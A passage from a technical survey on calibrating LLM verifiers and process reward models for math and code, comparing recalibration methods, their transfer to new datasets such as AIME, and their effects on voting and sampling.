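Some models can give only the slower, reasoned verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) compared quick verdicts, limited to 10 tokens, with reasoned verdicts of up to 8,192 tokens. Models that always reason first used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, so there was no direct "yes" probability to read.

### Twenty-four votes out of thirty-two

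Suppose 24 of 32 arguments end in "yes" and the rest in "no", all with token probabilities near 0 or 1. The estimate is 24/32 = 0.75. If the arguments are independent samples, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{32}} = 0.077.$$

The verifier's overall probability of "yes" could therefore easily be 0.65 or 0.85. Halving the standard error takes four times as many arguments.

When the token probabilities are less extreme, averaging them is more precise than counting votes. For example, three quarters of the arguments might give 0.9 and the rest 0.3. The average is again 0.75, but its standard error over 32 arguments is only 0.046. Counting a sampled "yes" or "no" from each argument would raise the standard error back to 0.077, because sampling the verdicts adds noise.

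More arguments bring the estimate closer to the verifier's overall probability, but that probability can be wrong. Suppose only half of the solutions that this verifier gives an overall probability of 0.75 are correct. The table shows the expected squared distance between the estimate and the correct forecast of 0.50.

| Arguments | Standard error | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
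| 8 | 0.153 | 0.0625 | 0.0234 | 0.0859 |
| 32 | 0.077 | 0.0625 | 0.0059 | 0.0684 |
| 128 | 0.038 | 0.0625 | 0.0015 | 0.0640 |
| 512 | 0.019 | 0.0625 | 0.0004 | 0.0629 |

Using 512 arguments instead of 32 takes sixteen times as much compute and removes 8% of the error. A recalibration curve that maps 0.75 to 0.50 would remove most of the remaining error.

Bias of this kind arises when most of the verifier's arguments go wrong in the same way. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), for example, Qwen3-8B judged a set of answers of which about 36% were correct. It accepted 64% of them when it saw only the answers and 94% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. The wrong answers it accepted in the second case made up 58% of the whole set. Sampling such a judge many times would mostly repeat its mistakes.

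### What GenRM measured

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues mainly tested how well GenRM picks the best of several solutions. The reasoning version, built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Without training on MATH, it raised the share there from 28% to 44.6%. The direct version did about as well as an ordinary ORM or slightly better.

Averaging also helped. On GSM8K, averaging over just two arguments beat using the single argument the verifier produces when it always picks the most probable token. This is evidence that averaging reduces noise in the ranking.

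Their second measure was how often the verifier classifies a solution correctly. It uses the score a little more directly, because it requires a cut-off, but it still doesn't measure calibration. A verifier that gave 0.51 to every correct solution and 0.49 to every incorrect one would be perfect on both measures and badly calibrated. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated uncertainty might explain why GenRM generalises well to new problems, but they report no ECE or Brier score in their main experiments that could confirm this.

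### Uncertainty about single steps

Ye and colleagues applied the averaged form to individual steps. Their verifier, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, had no special training for the task. They tested it on 1,152 steps from solutions to 150 MATH problems, taken from the human-labelled dataset PRM800K. Of these steps, 129 contained an error.

Their method, CoT Entropy, works as follows:

1. Sample ten critiques of the step, each ending in a "yes" or "no" to whether it contains an error.
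2. Normalise the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after each critique.
3. Average them over the critiques to get a single probability of error, $p$.
4. Compute the entropy, $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

The entropy is 0.61 when $p$ is either 0.7 or 0.3, close to its maximum of 0.69 at $p = 0.5$. It therefore measures how uncertain the verifier is, but not whether the step is probably right or wrong. For a probability, the procedure ends at step 3.

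Ye and colleagues used CoT Entropy to predict when the verifier's own verdict was mistaken, with an AUROC of 0.680. The best alternative, which measures how much the critiques differ in meaning, reached 0.661, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. CoT Entropy also did better than a version that only counts verdicts, so the token probabilities added some information beyond the counts.

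They then split the entropy into the average uncertainty of the "yes" and "no" tokens after each critique and the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between critiques. Disagreement alone found mistaken verdicts almost as well as the total entropy did. This fits the idea that most of a reasoning verifier's uncertainty comes from which argument it happens to write.

They report no Brier score or ECE, but the accuracy and F1 score of the verdicts allow a rough check of calibration. F1 combines the share of errors the verifier found with the share of flagged steps that really contained an error. With reasoning, the verifier's accuracy was 77.4% and its F1 was 0.400. Given 129 true errors, these figures imply that it flagged about 305 steps, or 26%, when only 11% contained an error. Fewer than three in ten of the flagged steps were actually wrong. Without reasoning, it flagged about 14%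 of steps, much closer to the true share, but found only about 51 of the errors instead of 87.

So after reasoning, this verifier underestimated the probability that steps were correct, whereas Park and colleagues' PRMs overestimated the probability of success. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different targets and different models. Human labellers may also have rated some of the flagged steps neutral, which Ye and colleagues counted as free of errors. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that every verifier needs its scores lowered.

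### Saturation in direct verdicts

Scores cluster near 0 and 1 even when a verifier answers without reasoning. In each of Gulati and Wunder's six combinations of model and dataset, 68% to 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. They chose not to report calibration because their application needs only a ranking, but one of their results implies that calibration was poor.

Llama-3.1-8B judged its own MATH solutions, 49% of which were wrong. Its verdicts alone had an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than chance, so about 47% of them were mistaken. Yet 68% of its scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Even if every verdict for the other 32% was mistaken, at least 15% of all the solutions had both an extreme score and a mistaken verdict. The judge was therefore wrong on more than a fifth of the solutions with extreme scores, while a calibrated judge would be wrong on at most about 2% of them.

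The extreme scores still contained useful information. When Gulati and Wunder ranked the same solutions by the exact probability of "yes" instead of the verdict, the AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.696, and for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 0.582 to 0.873. A solution scored 0.9999 was more likely to be correct than one scored 0.99, and a good correction should use that difference.

Recalibration can't recover information that the "yes" probability doesn't capture, though. Gulati and Wunder also trained a small network on the model's internal activations just before the verdict. On Llama's MATH solutions, the network's AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.696 for the "yes" probability, but it needed thousands of labelled solutions for training.

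### Recalibrating the logit difference

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all apply to the logit difference $d$ between "yes" and "no". As with a PRM, saturated scores remain distinct as logits. Temperature scaling with $T = 4$ turns normalised scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 into 0.76 and 0.91, and isotonic regression can also give them different values. Neither method can separate scores that the software has rounded to the same value. Qwen2.5-7B gave only 137 distinct scores to the 1,319 GSM8K solutions it judged, although at most 58 solutions shared the same score.

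After one written argument, recalibration has less information to use. In the extreme case, every solution has $d = 9$ or $d = -9$. Suppose 80% of the solutions with a "yes" verdict are correct and 15% of those with a "no" verdict. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling both forecast exactly 0.80 and 0.15. Temperature scaling must give two values that add up to 1, such as 0.82 and 0.18. All three methods may be well calibrated or nearly so, but each gives only two distinct forecasts, and no recalibration curve can separate a solution that would win 31 of 32 votes from one that would win 20.

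*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) argues that calibration methods for the logits of a single token don't apply to judges that reason first. This seems too strong if it means recalibration is impossible, because one can still fit a curve to the final token's logit difference or to the average over many arguments. The objection is right about the single token, whose probability leaves out the uncertainty over arguments.

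### Recalibrating the average

An average over arguments has to be converted to a logit before temperature or Platt scaling can use it. A vote of 24 out of 32 gives ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, but a unanimous vote gives an infinite logit. A common remedy is to add half a vote to each side, so that 32 out of 32 becomes 32.5/33 = 0.985, with a logit of 4.2. Isotonic regression doesn't need the conversion, because it can assign a success rate directly to each of the 33 possible counts, though with a small calibration set it will give many neighboring counts the same rate.

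Saturation does the most harm when votes are unanimous. If all 32 votes are "yes" for 60% of solutions, those solutions get the same corrected score, however well the curve fits. Their average token probabilities may still differ slightly, which is a good reason to keep the averages.

Averaging logits instead of probabilities gives a single extreme argument far too much influence. If one argument has a logit difference of 9 and three have −1, the average is 1.5, which converts to a score of 0.82, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.45. As with an ensemble, the correction should come after the averaging.

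The calibration set should also use the same number of arguments per solution as the finished system. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of solution. For the first kind, which is correct 95% of the time, each argument ends in "yes" with probability 0.9. For the second, which is correct half the time, that probability is 0.6. If 6 of 8 arguments end in "yes", the right forecast is 0.69. If 24 of 32 do, it is 0.59, because the larger sample is stronger evidence that the solution is of the second kind. The average is 0.75 in both cases, so a single calibration curve can't give both forecasts.

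### Measurements on mathematics and code

Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the most direct calibration figures for token probabilities. The relevant figures are for their baseline, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the solution and chooses an option letter without reasoning. They work for FuturixAI and were promoting the company's own judge, which has a specially trained output layer. This gave them an incentive to make the baseline look worse, though they gave both models the same prompt and calibration labels.

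| What the baseline judged | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 answers to MATH problems | 0.133 | 0.062 (on the data used for fitting) |
| 1,024 answers to programming tasks | 0.211 | not reported for a fit on code |
| 16,548 solution steps from ProcessBench | 0.211 | 0.015 (100 labelled solutions for fitting) |

The Platt curve for MATH has a slope of 0.72 and an intercept of −0.80. It lowers scores of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.50 to 0.88, 0.69 and 0.31 respectively, so the judge's scores were too high.

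The improvement on steps is large, and it also shows in the Brier score, which fell from 0.122 to 0.058. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested on solutions outside the 100 they used for fitting. With the same 100 labelled solutions, the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached a slightly better Brier score of 0.051. The labels mark whether a step is correct, which is what that PRM was built to judge, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of success.

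For finished answers, the gain looks smaller when compared with a constant forecast. Across all five subjects in PPE, the recalibrated judge had a Brier score of 0.222. About 47% of the answers were correct, so always predicting 0.47 would score 0.249. FuturixAI's own judge scored 0.184. The baseline looks well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.059, but most of the uncertainty about individual answers remained.

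Code was the hardest subject for calibration before any correction. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a judge that reads a program without running it can't see the unusual input on which a hidden test will fail. If so, neither the token nor the model's understanding of the text contains the missing information. Recalibration can lower the scores to match the average failure rate, but running the program would be far more informative.

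### Stated confidence

A verifier can also write its confidence as a number. *$V_1$* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the final answer is certainly correct and 5 means that the verifier is unsure. The written number is a single sample, and the token probabilities behind it contain more information. For example, if the verifier gives 8 a probability of 0.6, 9 a probability of 0.1 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the most probable rating is 8 but the expected rating is 7.2.

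*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) applies this idea to models that state a confidence, such as 0.8, in their answers to mathematics and programming problems. It replaces the written digit with the probability-weighted average of the possible digits. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested the same kind of average for judges on RewardBench. For Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning, comparing two responses by their mean scores instead of their most probable scores lowered the squared error from 0.192 to 0.155. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.118 to 0.102. Each label is 0 or 1, so this error is a Brier score, but for predicting which response is preferred, not whether an answer is correct.

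There seems to be no direct comparison yet of one verifier's "yes" probabilities with its stated confidence on mathematics. The nearest result is from *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, which compared its verifier's score with the confidence that solvers stated in their own answers. On the same 958 items, the ECE was 0.093 for the verifier and 0.139 for the solvers. The solvers' mean confidence was 0.87 and their accuracy was 0.83, so overall overconfidence accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.139. But this compares an external verifier with solvers rating their own answers, and the verifier's score isn't a token probability.

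### Reinforcement learning can push the token to an extreme

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for good outputs and makes those outputs more likely. Suppose a verifier earns 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and 70% of the solutions that look alike to it are correct. If it answers "yes" with probability $s$, its expected reward is

$$0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s.$$

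The reward is highest at $s = 1$, so training pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1, whereas cross-entropy training would have settled at 0.7. A verifier trained on this reward may become more accurate while its token probability becomes useless as a forecast. Rewarding a stated confidence by its Brier score avoids the problem, because the verifier then does best by stating 0.7.

The evidence on verifiers before and after training is more encouraging, but it concerns written ratings. *Calibrated Reasoning* found that its verifier initially gave almost everything a high rating. During training, the ratings became better calibrated and varied less between samples, on both easy and hard problems. The verifier also learned to recognise when both of the solutions it was given were wrong. The results are presented as charts of ratings, so they don't show what happened to the token probabilities.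 For anyone averaging samples, less variation makes each rating more reliable if the verifier is right, but hides the disagreement that would have revealed a mistake if it is wrong.

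## How much of the gain survives a change of dataset?

Recalibration estimates the average success probability of partial solutions that look the same to the method. For temperature scaling and isotonic regression, these are partial solutions with the same score. For a quantile head, they are partial solutions with the same internal representation in the PRM. If $s$ stands for the information a method uses, the method estimates

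$$\mathbb{E}[p \mid s],$$

and its correction carries over to a new dataset only if this average is the same there.

### Problems, solver, subject and format

A new dataset can bring new problems, a new solver, a new subject or a new way of writing solutions. New problems change which texts share a score, but they don't change the success probability of any given text. A new solver does change that probability. The table shows how each change can break the main methods.

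| Change | Score-only curve | Quantile head or optimal transport | Difficulty-conditioned curve | Ensemble with downward shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Equal scores may now go with harder problems | Fails if the representation misses what makes the new problems hard | Fails if problems within a difficulty group get harder | Works only if the members disagree more on the new problems |
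| Solver | Wrong by the average solver gap at each score | Wrong unless the writing style reveals the solver's strength | Needs a new difficulty estimate for each solver | The members may agree on the old solver's success rate |
| Subject | The score may no longer separate good steps from bad ones | Has to extrapolate to unfamiliar text | Difficulty may have a different scale | All members share the same unfamiliar representation |
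| Solution format | Longer or shorter steps shift the scores | Step position and representation both shift | Step position no longer indicates the same difficulty | All members receive the same shifted input |

Most of the evidence concerns new problems. Park and colleagues fitted a correction for each solver on MATH problems and tested it with the same solver on AIME. Attempts on AIME may be longer, so the format can change a little too.

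### The fine-tuned quantile head on AIME

The table gives Park and colleagues' results on the 60 AIME problems. The fourth column gives the upper limit on a constant forecast's Brier score, calculated as before from the solver's single-attempt success rate.

| Solver | Brier before | Brier after | Constant, at most | ECE after | Average calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.131 |
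| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.227 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.399 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.289 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.289 | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0.283 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.385 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.157 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.126 |

Recalibration lowers the Brier score by 75% to 99% on AIME, compared with 18% to 71% on MATH500, and the final score is lower on AIME for all six solvers. Part of the reason is that very low success rates are easier to forecast. The upper limit on the Brier score of the best constant forecast is 0.004 to 0.121 on AIME, but 0.160 to 0.249 on MATH500. The PRM's error before recalibration was also larger on AIME for five of the six solvers, so there was more error to remove.

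Park and colleagues report that score-only methods mostly failed on AIME, but they show those results only in charts. Before the first step, a curve fitted to MATH gives most AIME problems the MATH success rate, because their scores are nearly the same. For R1-Qwen-7B, the curve forecasts about 0.76 when the success rate is 0.14, and this bias alone would add (0.76 − 0.14)² = 0.38 to the Brier score. For Llama-3.2-1B, which solves only 23% of MATH500, the same mistake would add 0.05. The error is therefore smallest for weak solvers, because their success rate can't fall as far.

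The strongest evidence that some of the gain carries over is that the quantile head distinguished between the two datasets. Using the head's 10% quantile, the sampling rule allocated R1-Qwen-7B an average of 20 solutions per problem on MATH500 and 62 on AIME, out of a maximum of 64. The head had no labels from AIME, so the text of the problems must have lowered its forecasts.

### Can the head tell AIME problems apart?

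Lower forecasts for AIME as a whole don't show that the head can distinguish one AIME problem from another. For Llama-3.2-1B, the sampling rule gave the maximum of 64 solutions for every AIME problem, so the 10% quantile was always below about 0.07. This solver succeeds in 0.4% of its attempts, so a forecaster that always outputs zero would do about as well as the head. The zero forecaster's Brier score would equal the mean squared success rate, which is between 0.0005 and 0.004 because rates from eight rollouts are multiples of 1/8. The head scored 0.003. About five sixths of its remaining squared error comes from underestimates, as expected if nearly all its forecasts were close to zero.

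For Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Llama-8B, a constant prediction equal to the AIME success rate would probably have a lower Brier score than the head. The most encouraging result is for R1-Qwen-7B, where the head's Brier score is well below the upper limit on the constant prediction's score.

But these limits use success rates over whole attempts, while the Brier scores cover partial solutions. Suppose attempts take 5 steps and succeed 90% of the time on an easy problem, and take 45 steps and succeed 10% of the time on a hard one. The average success rate over the two problems is 50%. If every step adds one partial solution, 90% of the partial solutions come from the hard problem, so the average success rate over partial solutions is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

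If long attempts fail more often on AIME, a constant prediction is harder to beat than it appears from the table. For R1-Qwen-7B, the constant would match the head if the success rate over partial solutions were 7.5% instead of 14%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the head could beat the constant only if that rate were above 4.3%, and the rate over whole attempts is 2.7%. Park and colleagues could resolve this by reporting the mean and variance of the success rates in their test data.

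The average calibration errors point to a weakness that does not show up in ECE. For Llama-3.1-8B, ECE is 0.08 but the average calibration error is 0.40. If all ten bins were occupied and no partial solution ever succeeded, the average calibration error would be about 0.50. The head therefore seems to give mostly low forecasts, which are roughly right, and a few high ones, which are usually wrong. Anyone who uses the corrected scores to find the rare promising attempt on a hard problem depends on those few high forecasts.

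The correction has a different side effect for the R1 solvers. It lowers the head's predictions for some attempts that go on to succeed. For R1-Qwen-7B, underestimates contributed 0.013 to the Brier score before the correction and 0.036 after it, about half of the remaining error.

### Ma and colleagues report much larger errors

Ma and colleagues also fitted their corrections on MATH and tested them on AIME, with the same PRM and the same six solvers. Their ECEs are far higher.

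| Solver | Uncorrected: Park and colleagues | Uncorrected: Ma and colleagues | Fine-tuned quantile head (Park) | Quantile regression (Ma) | Optimal transport (Ma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.575 | 0.004 | 0.514 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.617 | 0.078 | 0.551 | 0.401 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.401 | 0.684 | 0.087 | 0.517 | 0.340 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.355 | 0.564 | 0.098 | 0.473 | 0.301 |
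| R1-Llama-8B | 0.476 | 0.765 | 0.076 | 0.416 | 0.396 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.508 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.433 | 0.423 |

For R1-Qwen-7B, quantile regression has an ECE of 0.092 on MATH and 0.433 on AIME, while optimal transport has 0.031 and 0.423. These increases overstate the effect of changing datasets, because the MATH figures include problems used in training. But the AIME results are still poor. For all six solvers, both methods have a Brier score above the upper limit for always predicting the solver's AIME success rate. Optimal transport comes closest to that limit with Llama-3.2-1B, where it scores 0.018 against a limit of 0.004.

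Percentage improvements overstate how well optimal transport works on the new problems. It lowered the Brier score by an average of 66% on AIME and 44% on MATH, but the reduction was larger on AIME because the uncorrected scores were so bad there. After correction, the Brier score was still worse on AIME than on MATH for five of the six solvers.

### Why do the two papers disagree?

The uncorrected scores are the best clue, because no training affects them. Both papers used the same released PRM, and Ma and colleagues say they computed their calibration measures on Park and colleagues' published dataset. The uncorrected ECE for R1-Qwen-7B should therefore be the same in both papers, but one reports 0.508 and the other 0.770, so something in the evaluation must differ.

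Weighting is one possible explanation. Ma and colleagues describe their Brier score as a mean over pairs of problem and response. If each response counts once, long attempts have less influence than in an average over all partial solutions, and early partial solutions have more influence. Early partial solutions tend to score high because they contain few mistakes so far. The implied mean scores fit this explanation. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, the mean is about 0.24 in Park and colleagues' results and 0.58 in Ma and colleagues'.

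Weighting may not fully explain the difference between the two papers' results. Underestimates contribute 0.0126 to the uncorrected Brier score for R1-Qwen-7B in Park and colleagues' results but only 0.0005 in Ma and colleagues'. For weighting alone to explain this gap, it would have to remove almost every case in which the solver recovered after a low score. The papers may also differ in which partial solutions they count or how they read the PRM's score.

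Several other differences matter less:

- Ma and colleagues used 12 bins for ECE. When nearly every bin shows overestimation, ECE is close to the mean score minus the mean success rate, whatever the number of bins.
- They scored optimal transport by its mean and quantile regression by its median. Park and colleagues also used the median, so this can't explain the gap between the two quantile methods.
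- They trained on 400 of the 500 calibration problems and kept 100 for deciding when to stop. Losing a fifth of the data is unlikely to raise ECE from 0.07 to 0.43.
- They list 90 AIME problems, with 60 from 2025, where Park and colleagues count 30. The 90 problems appear to belong to their tests of answer selection and not to the calibration results.

The training method probably explains part of the disagreement. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM, while Ma and colleagues left it unchanged. On average, Park and colleagues' correction left 17% of the uncorrected Brier score, compared with 34% for optimal transport and 53% for Ma and colleagues' quantile regression. Each figure is relative to the paper's own baseline, which removes only some of the effect of the different evaluations, so it is still unknown how much of the advantage comes from fine-tuning.

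### A correction can point the wrong way

With Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B as the process reward model, Ma and colleagues' corrections made AIME forecasts worse on average. Quantile regression raised the Brier score for all six solvers, and optimal transport raised it for four. The largest increase was from 0.172 to 0.466, for R1-Qwen-7B with optimal transport.

The errors before correction suggest why. On MATH problems, this PRM mostly underestimated R1-Qwen-7B, and overestimates made up only 31% of the squared error. A correction trained on those problems learns to raise the scores. On AIME, overestimates made up 78% of the squared error, so the scores needed lowering. R1-Llama-8B shows the same reversal. (For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the PRM overestimated success on both sets and optimal transport still made AIME worse, so reversal can't be the only cause.)

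Park and colleagues found that their head beat the score-only methods on AIME with this PRM too. Still, applying a correction to a new dataset is risky without first checking on a few labelled solutions whether the uncorrected scores are too high or too low.

### New benchmarks with the same solver

Qiao and colleagues test a change of problems more cleanly. They trained a PRM on 80% of VisualPRM400K-v1.1 and used the other 20%, relabeled with 16 rollouts from InternVL3-8B, as a calibration set. The same solver produced the rollouts for four other benchmarks. The table gives the Brier score on each benchmark and the average ECE.

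| Method | MathVision | MathVerse (vision only) | MathVista | MMStar | Average Brier | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.293 | 0.265 | 0.215 | 0.267 | 0.260 | 0.290 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.257 | 0.242 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.280 |
| Histogram binning | 0.315 | 0.285 | 0.239 | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.297 |
| Quantile head | 0.163 | 0.190 | 0.134 | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.187 |
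| BayesianPRM | 0.104 | 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| Constant forecast, at most | 0.210 | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0 |

Isotonic regression is the most informative case because it has zero calibration error on its own calibration set, where it matches the average success rate in every block. With a calibration set this large, the error on further problems from the same source should also be small. Nearly all of the 0.280 calibration error must therefore come from the change of benchmark. Overestimates account for 95% of the squared error, so partial solutions with a given score succeed less often on the new benchmarks than in the calibration set.

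The score-only methods may even have done harm. All three have a higher average Brier score than Qiao and colleagues' standard PRM, which scored 0.209 without any correction. That PRM had trained on the full dataset, though, and Qiao and colleagues report no uncorrected results for the version they recalibrated. The quantile head and BayesianPRM, which both use the PRM's representation, stay below the constant's upper limit on every benchmark. (Qiao and colleagues built their own version of the quantile head for problems with images, and it was a rival to their method.)

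BayesianPRM also gives a rough idea of how much a change of solver worsens calibration. In the main experiments, the labels for its belief network came from the older InternVL2.5 models, and its average ECE was 0.186. With labels from InternVL3-8B, the solver used in the test, ECE fell to 0.126. The benchmarks were the same, so about a third of the ECE seems to have come from using another solver's labels. None of the three papers tests this directly by fitting a correction for one solver and applying it to another.

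### A verifier moves to new problems

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, as generative verifiers that reason before judging whether a proposed answer is correct. They trained the verifiers on GSM8K problems and tested them on SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems. Qwen3-0.6B wrote the proposed answers for both datasets, so the problems changed but the solver, subject and format stayed much the same.

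The paper compares its own method of training the verifier, PRDO, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final verdicts. PRDO applies the Brier score to the answer probabilities after each written argument. The paper measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from mistaken ones by accepting verdicts from most to least confident and averaging the error rate among those accepted so far. PRDO had a lower average error rate for both models on SVAMP and in a second transfer, from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro to science questions from ARC-Challenge. The difference ranged from 0.023 to 0.137 across the four comparisons.

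For the smaller verifier, better ranking came with lower accuracy. In a follow-up with five training runs per method, its accuracy was 2.0 percentage points lower than GRPO's on GSM8K and 4.0 points lower on SVAMP.

Gao and colleagues scored every transfer twice, once with the temperature fitted on the source task and once with a temperature refitted on labelled questions from the new task (200 for SVAMP). When a verdict has two options, temperature can't change how verdicts rank by confidence, so the ranking result is the same under both temperatures. That result therefore doesn't show that the verifier's probabilities remain calibrated.

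Refitting the temperature also seems to be the wrong fix for this change. About 53% of the proposed answers in the GSM8K test set were correct, compared with 68% in the SVAMP test set. If correct answers look the same in both sets, and incorrect answers do too, the logit of "correct" should rise by 0.64 from GSM8K to SVAMP. A probability of 0.2 would then become 0.32, 0.5 would become 0.65, and 0.8 would become 0.88. A refitted intercept could make this shift, but no temperature can raise all three probabilities.

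### Code, science and longer reasoning

Park and colleagues tested only mathematics and suggest code generation and agents as the next applications. Ma and colleagues also tested only mathematics, and they call transfer to other domains an open question. Qiao and colleagues used benchmarks that include MMStar, which is not purely mathematical, but they didn't fit a correction on mathematics and test it on code.

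Some of the gain may be lost when the dataset changes. The judge that Agnihotri and Kapoor used as a baseline was worse calibrated on programs than on mathematics answers, so the two subjects probably need different recalibration curves. Even a new curve can't supply the information that such a judge misses by not running the program.

The nearest evidence on a change of format comes from lengthening the verifier's own reasoning. Gao and colleagues took models trained to write arguments of at most 256 or 320 tokens and let them write up to 2,048. PRDO kept its advantage over GRPO on MMLU-Pro, but its models reached the limit more often. On GSM8K with the smaller model, 25.7% of PRDO's arguments were cut off, against 12.5% of GRPO's. The probability after an unfinished argument may mean something different from the probability after a finished one, so the test can't separate the effects of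 calibration and truncation. Gao and colleagues also fitted new temperatures for the longer format, so the test doesn't show whether the old ones would have worked.

### Correcting for a new success rate

If two datasets differ only in success rate, the logit shift that adapts an ORM to a new solver can also adapt forecasts from the old dataset to the new one. The shift is easiest to calculate as an odds correction, which multiplies the odds of each forecast by the odds of success in the new dataset divided by the odds of success in the old one.

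Suppose the old forecast is 0.8 and the dataset's success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The forecast's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The dataset's odds of success fall from 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, a factor of 0.25/2.33 = 0.107. Multiplying the forecast's odds by this factor gives 4 × 0.107 = 0.43, so the new forecast is 0.43/1.43 = 0.30.

The old forecasts must be calibrated. The usual assumption about the shift must also hold, which is that the distribution of scores stays the same among successful cases and among failed ones. For a PRM, a case is a partial solution together with one rollout, so both rates must be averaged over partial solutions, not over problems.

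The assumption about scores probably fails on harder problems, since Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept fewer of the correct solutions to them. In the earlier example of such a verifier, accepted solutions were correct 95% of the time on easy problems and 30% on hard ones. The odds correction lowers the forecast for hard problems from 0.95 to 0.36, which is still somewhat too high but much closer to the true rate of 0.30.

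The new rate can be estimated from a sample of checked answers. With 100 independent answers and a true rate of 0.2, the standard error is 0.04. An error of that size would move the corrected forecast in the first example from 0.30 to 0.25 or 0.35. With 20 answers, the standard error is about 0.09, and an error of that size would move the forecast to about 0.17 or 0.41.

In principle, one can estimate the new success rate without any labels by applying the odds correction with a first guess at the rate, averaging the corrected forecasts, using that average as the next guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing. This works only if the distribution of scores shifts when the success rate does. R1-Qwen-7B's success rate drops from 76% on MATH500 to 14% on AIME, but the PRM's scores before the first step are so similar on the two datasets that the procedure would estimate a much smaller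 drop.

### Refitting the intercept on a few labels

Refitting the intercept uses the new labels together with their scores. It keeps the old correction, converts each forecast $f$ to a logit, and adds one number $b$:

$$f' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\operatorname{logit}(f) + b)}}.$$

Fitting $b$ with cross-entropy makes the average new forecast equal the observed success rate. Suppose a developer checks ten solutions from a new dataset. Four have an old forecast of 0.9, three have 0.7 and three have 0.4, so 6.9 of them should be correct, but only three are. Setting $b$ to −2.1 lowers the forecasts to 0.52, 0.22 and 0.08, which add up to about 3 across the ten solutions.

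Ten labels are too few to rely on. The standard error of $b$ is about 0.76, so the forecast of 0.52 could easily be 0.34 or 0.70. With 100 independent labels in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.24 and the range narrows to between 0.46 and 0.58. Refitting a slope as well would require more labels, and fitting a new isotonic curve would require many more.

The odds correction also adds one number to every logit, but it calculates that number from the two success rates. Refitting the intercept gets the average forecast right on the labelled sample even when the score distributions have changed. Neither method can improve the ranking of problems. If the old curve gave every AIME problem a forecast of 0.76, the new intercept would give them all 0.14. Those forecasts would be calibrated but would not distinguish one problem from another.

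A single complete attempt can label all of its partial solutions, without eight rollouts for each one. The text after each partial solution is one rollout from it, so checking the final answer labels every step 0 or 1. These labels are noisy but correct on average, provided the attempt comes from the solver that will be used. Because all the labels from one attempt share the same outcome, 100 attempts at 100 different problems give far more information than 100 partial solutions from a few attempts.

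## When does better calibration change what the system does?

A correction can change every score and still leave every answer as it was. Its effect depends on how the system uses the scores.

| Use of the scores | What a strictly increasing correction can change |
|---|---|
| Picking the highest-scoring of N solutions | Nothing |
| Keeping the highest-scoring partial solutions in a beam search | Nothing |
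| Voting, with the scores as weights | The winning answer |
| Abstaining below a fixed score | How often the system abstains |
| Choosing how many solutions to sample | The number of samples |

The first two rows hold even if each problem has its own correction curve, because the system only compares solutions to the same problem.

### Votes and thresholds

Recalibration can change the winner of a weighted vote. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.70 each, while two give 15 and score 0.98 each. With the raw scores, 12 wins by 2.10 to 1.96. But if this solver's solutions are correct 20% of the time when they score 0.70 and 60% of the time when they score 0.98, the corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.60, and 15 wins by 1.20 to 0.60.

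Adding probabilities is not the best way to vote either. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weights for independent solutions with $m$ candidate answers, all equally plausible beforehand. Their formula has one term for the PRM's score and one for the solver's accuracy on the problem. By Bayes' rule, the two combine into

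$$w = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \ln(m-1),$$

where $c$ is the calibrated probability that the solution is correct. The weight is negative when $c$ is below $1/m$, so a poor solution counts against its own answer. In the example, with $m = 2$, the three votes for 12 add up to −4.16 and the two for 15 to +0.81.

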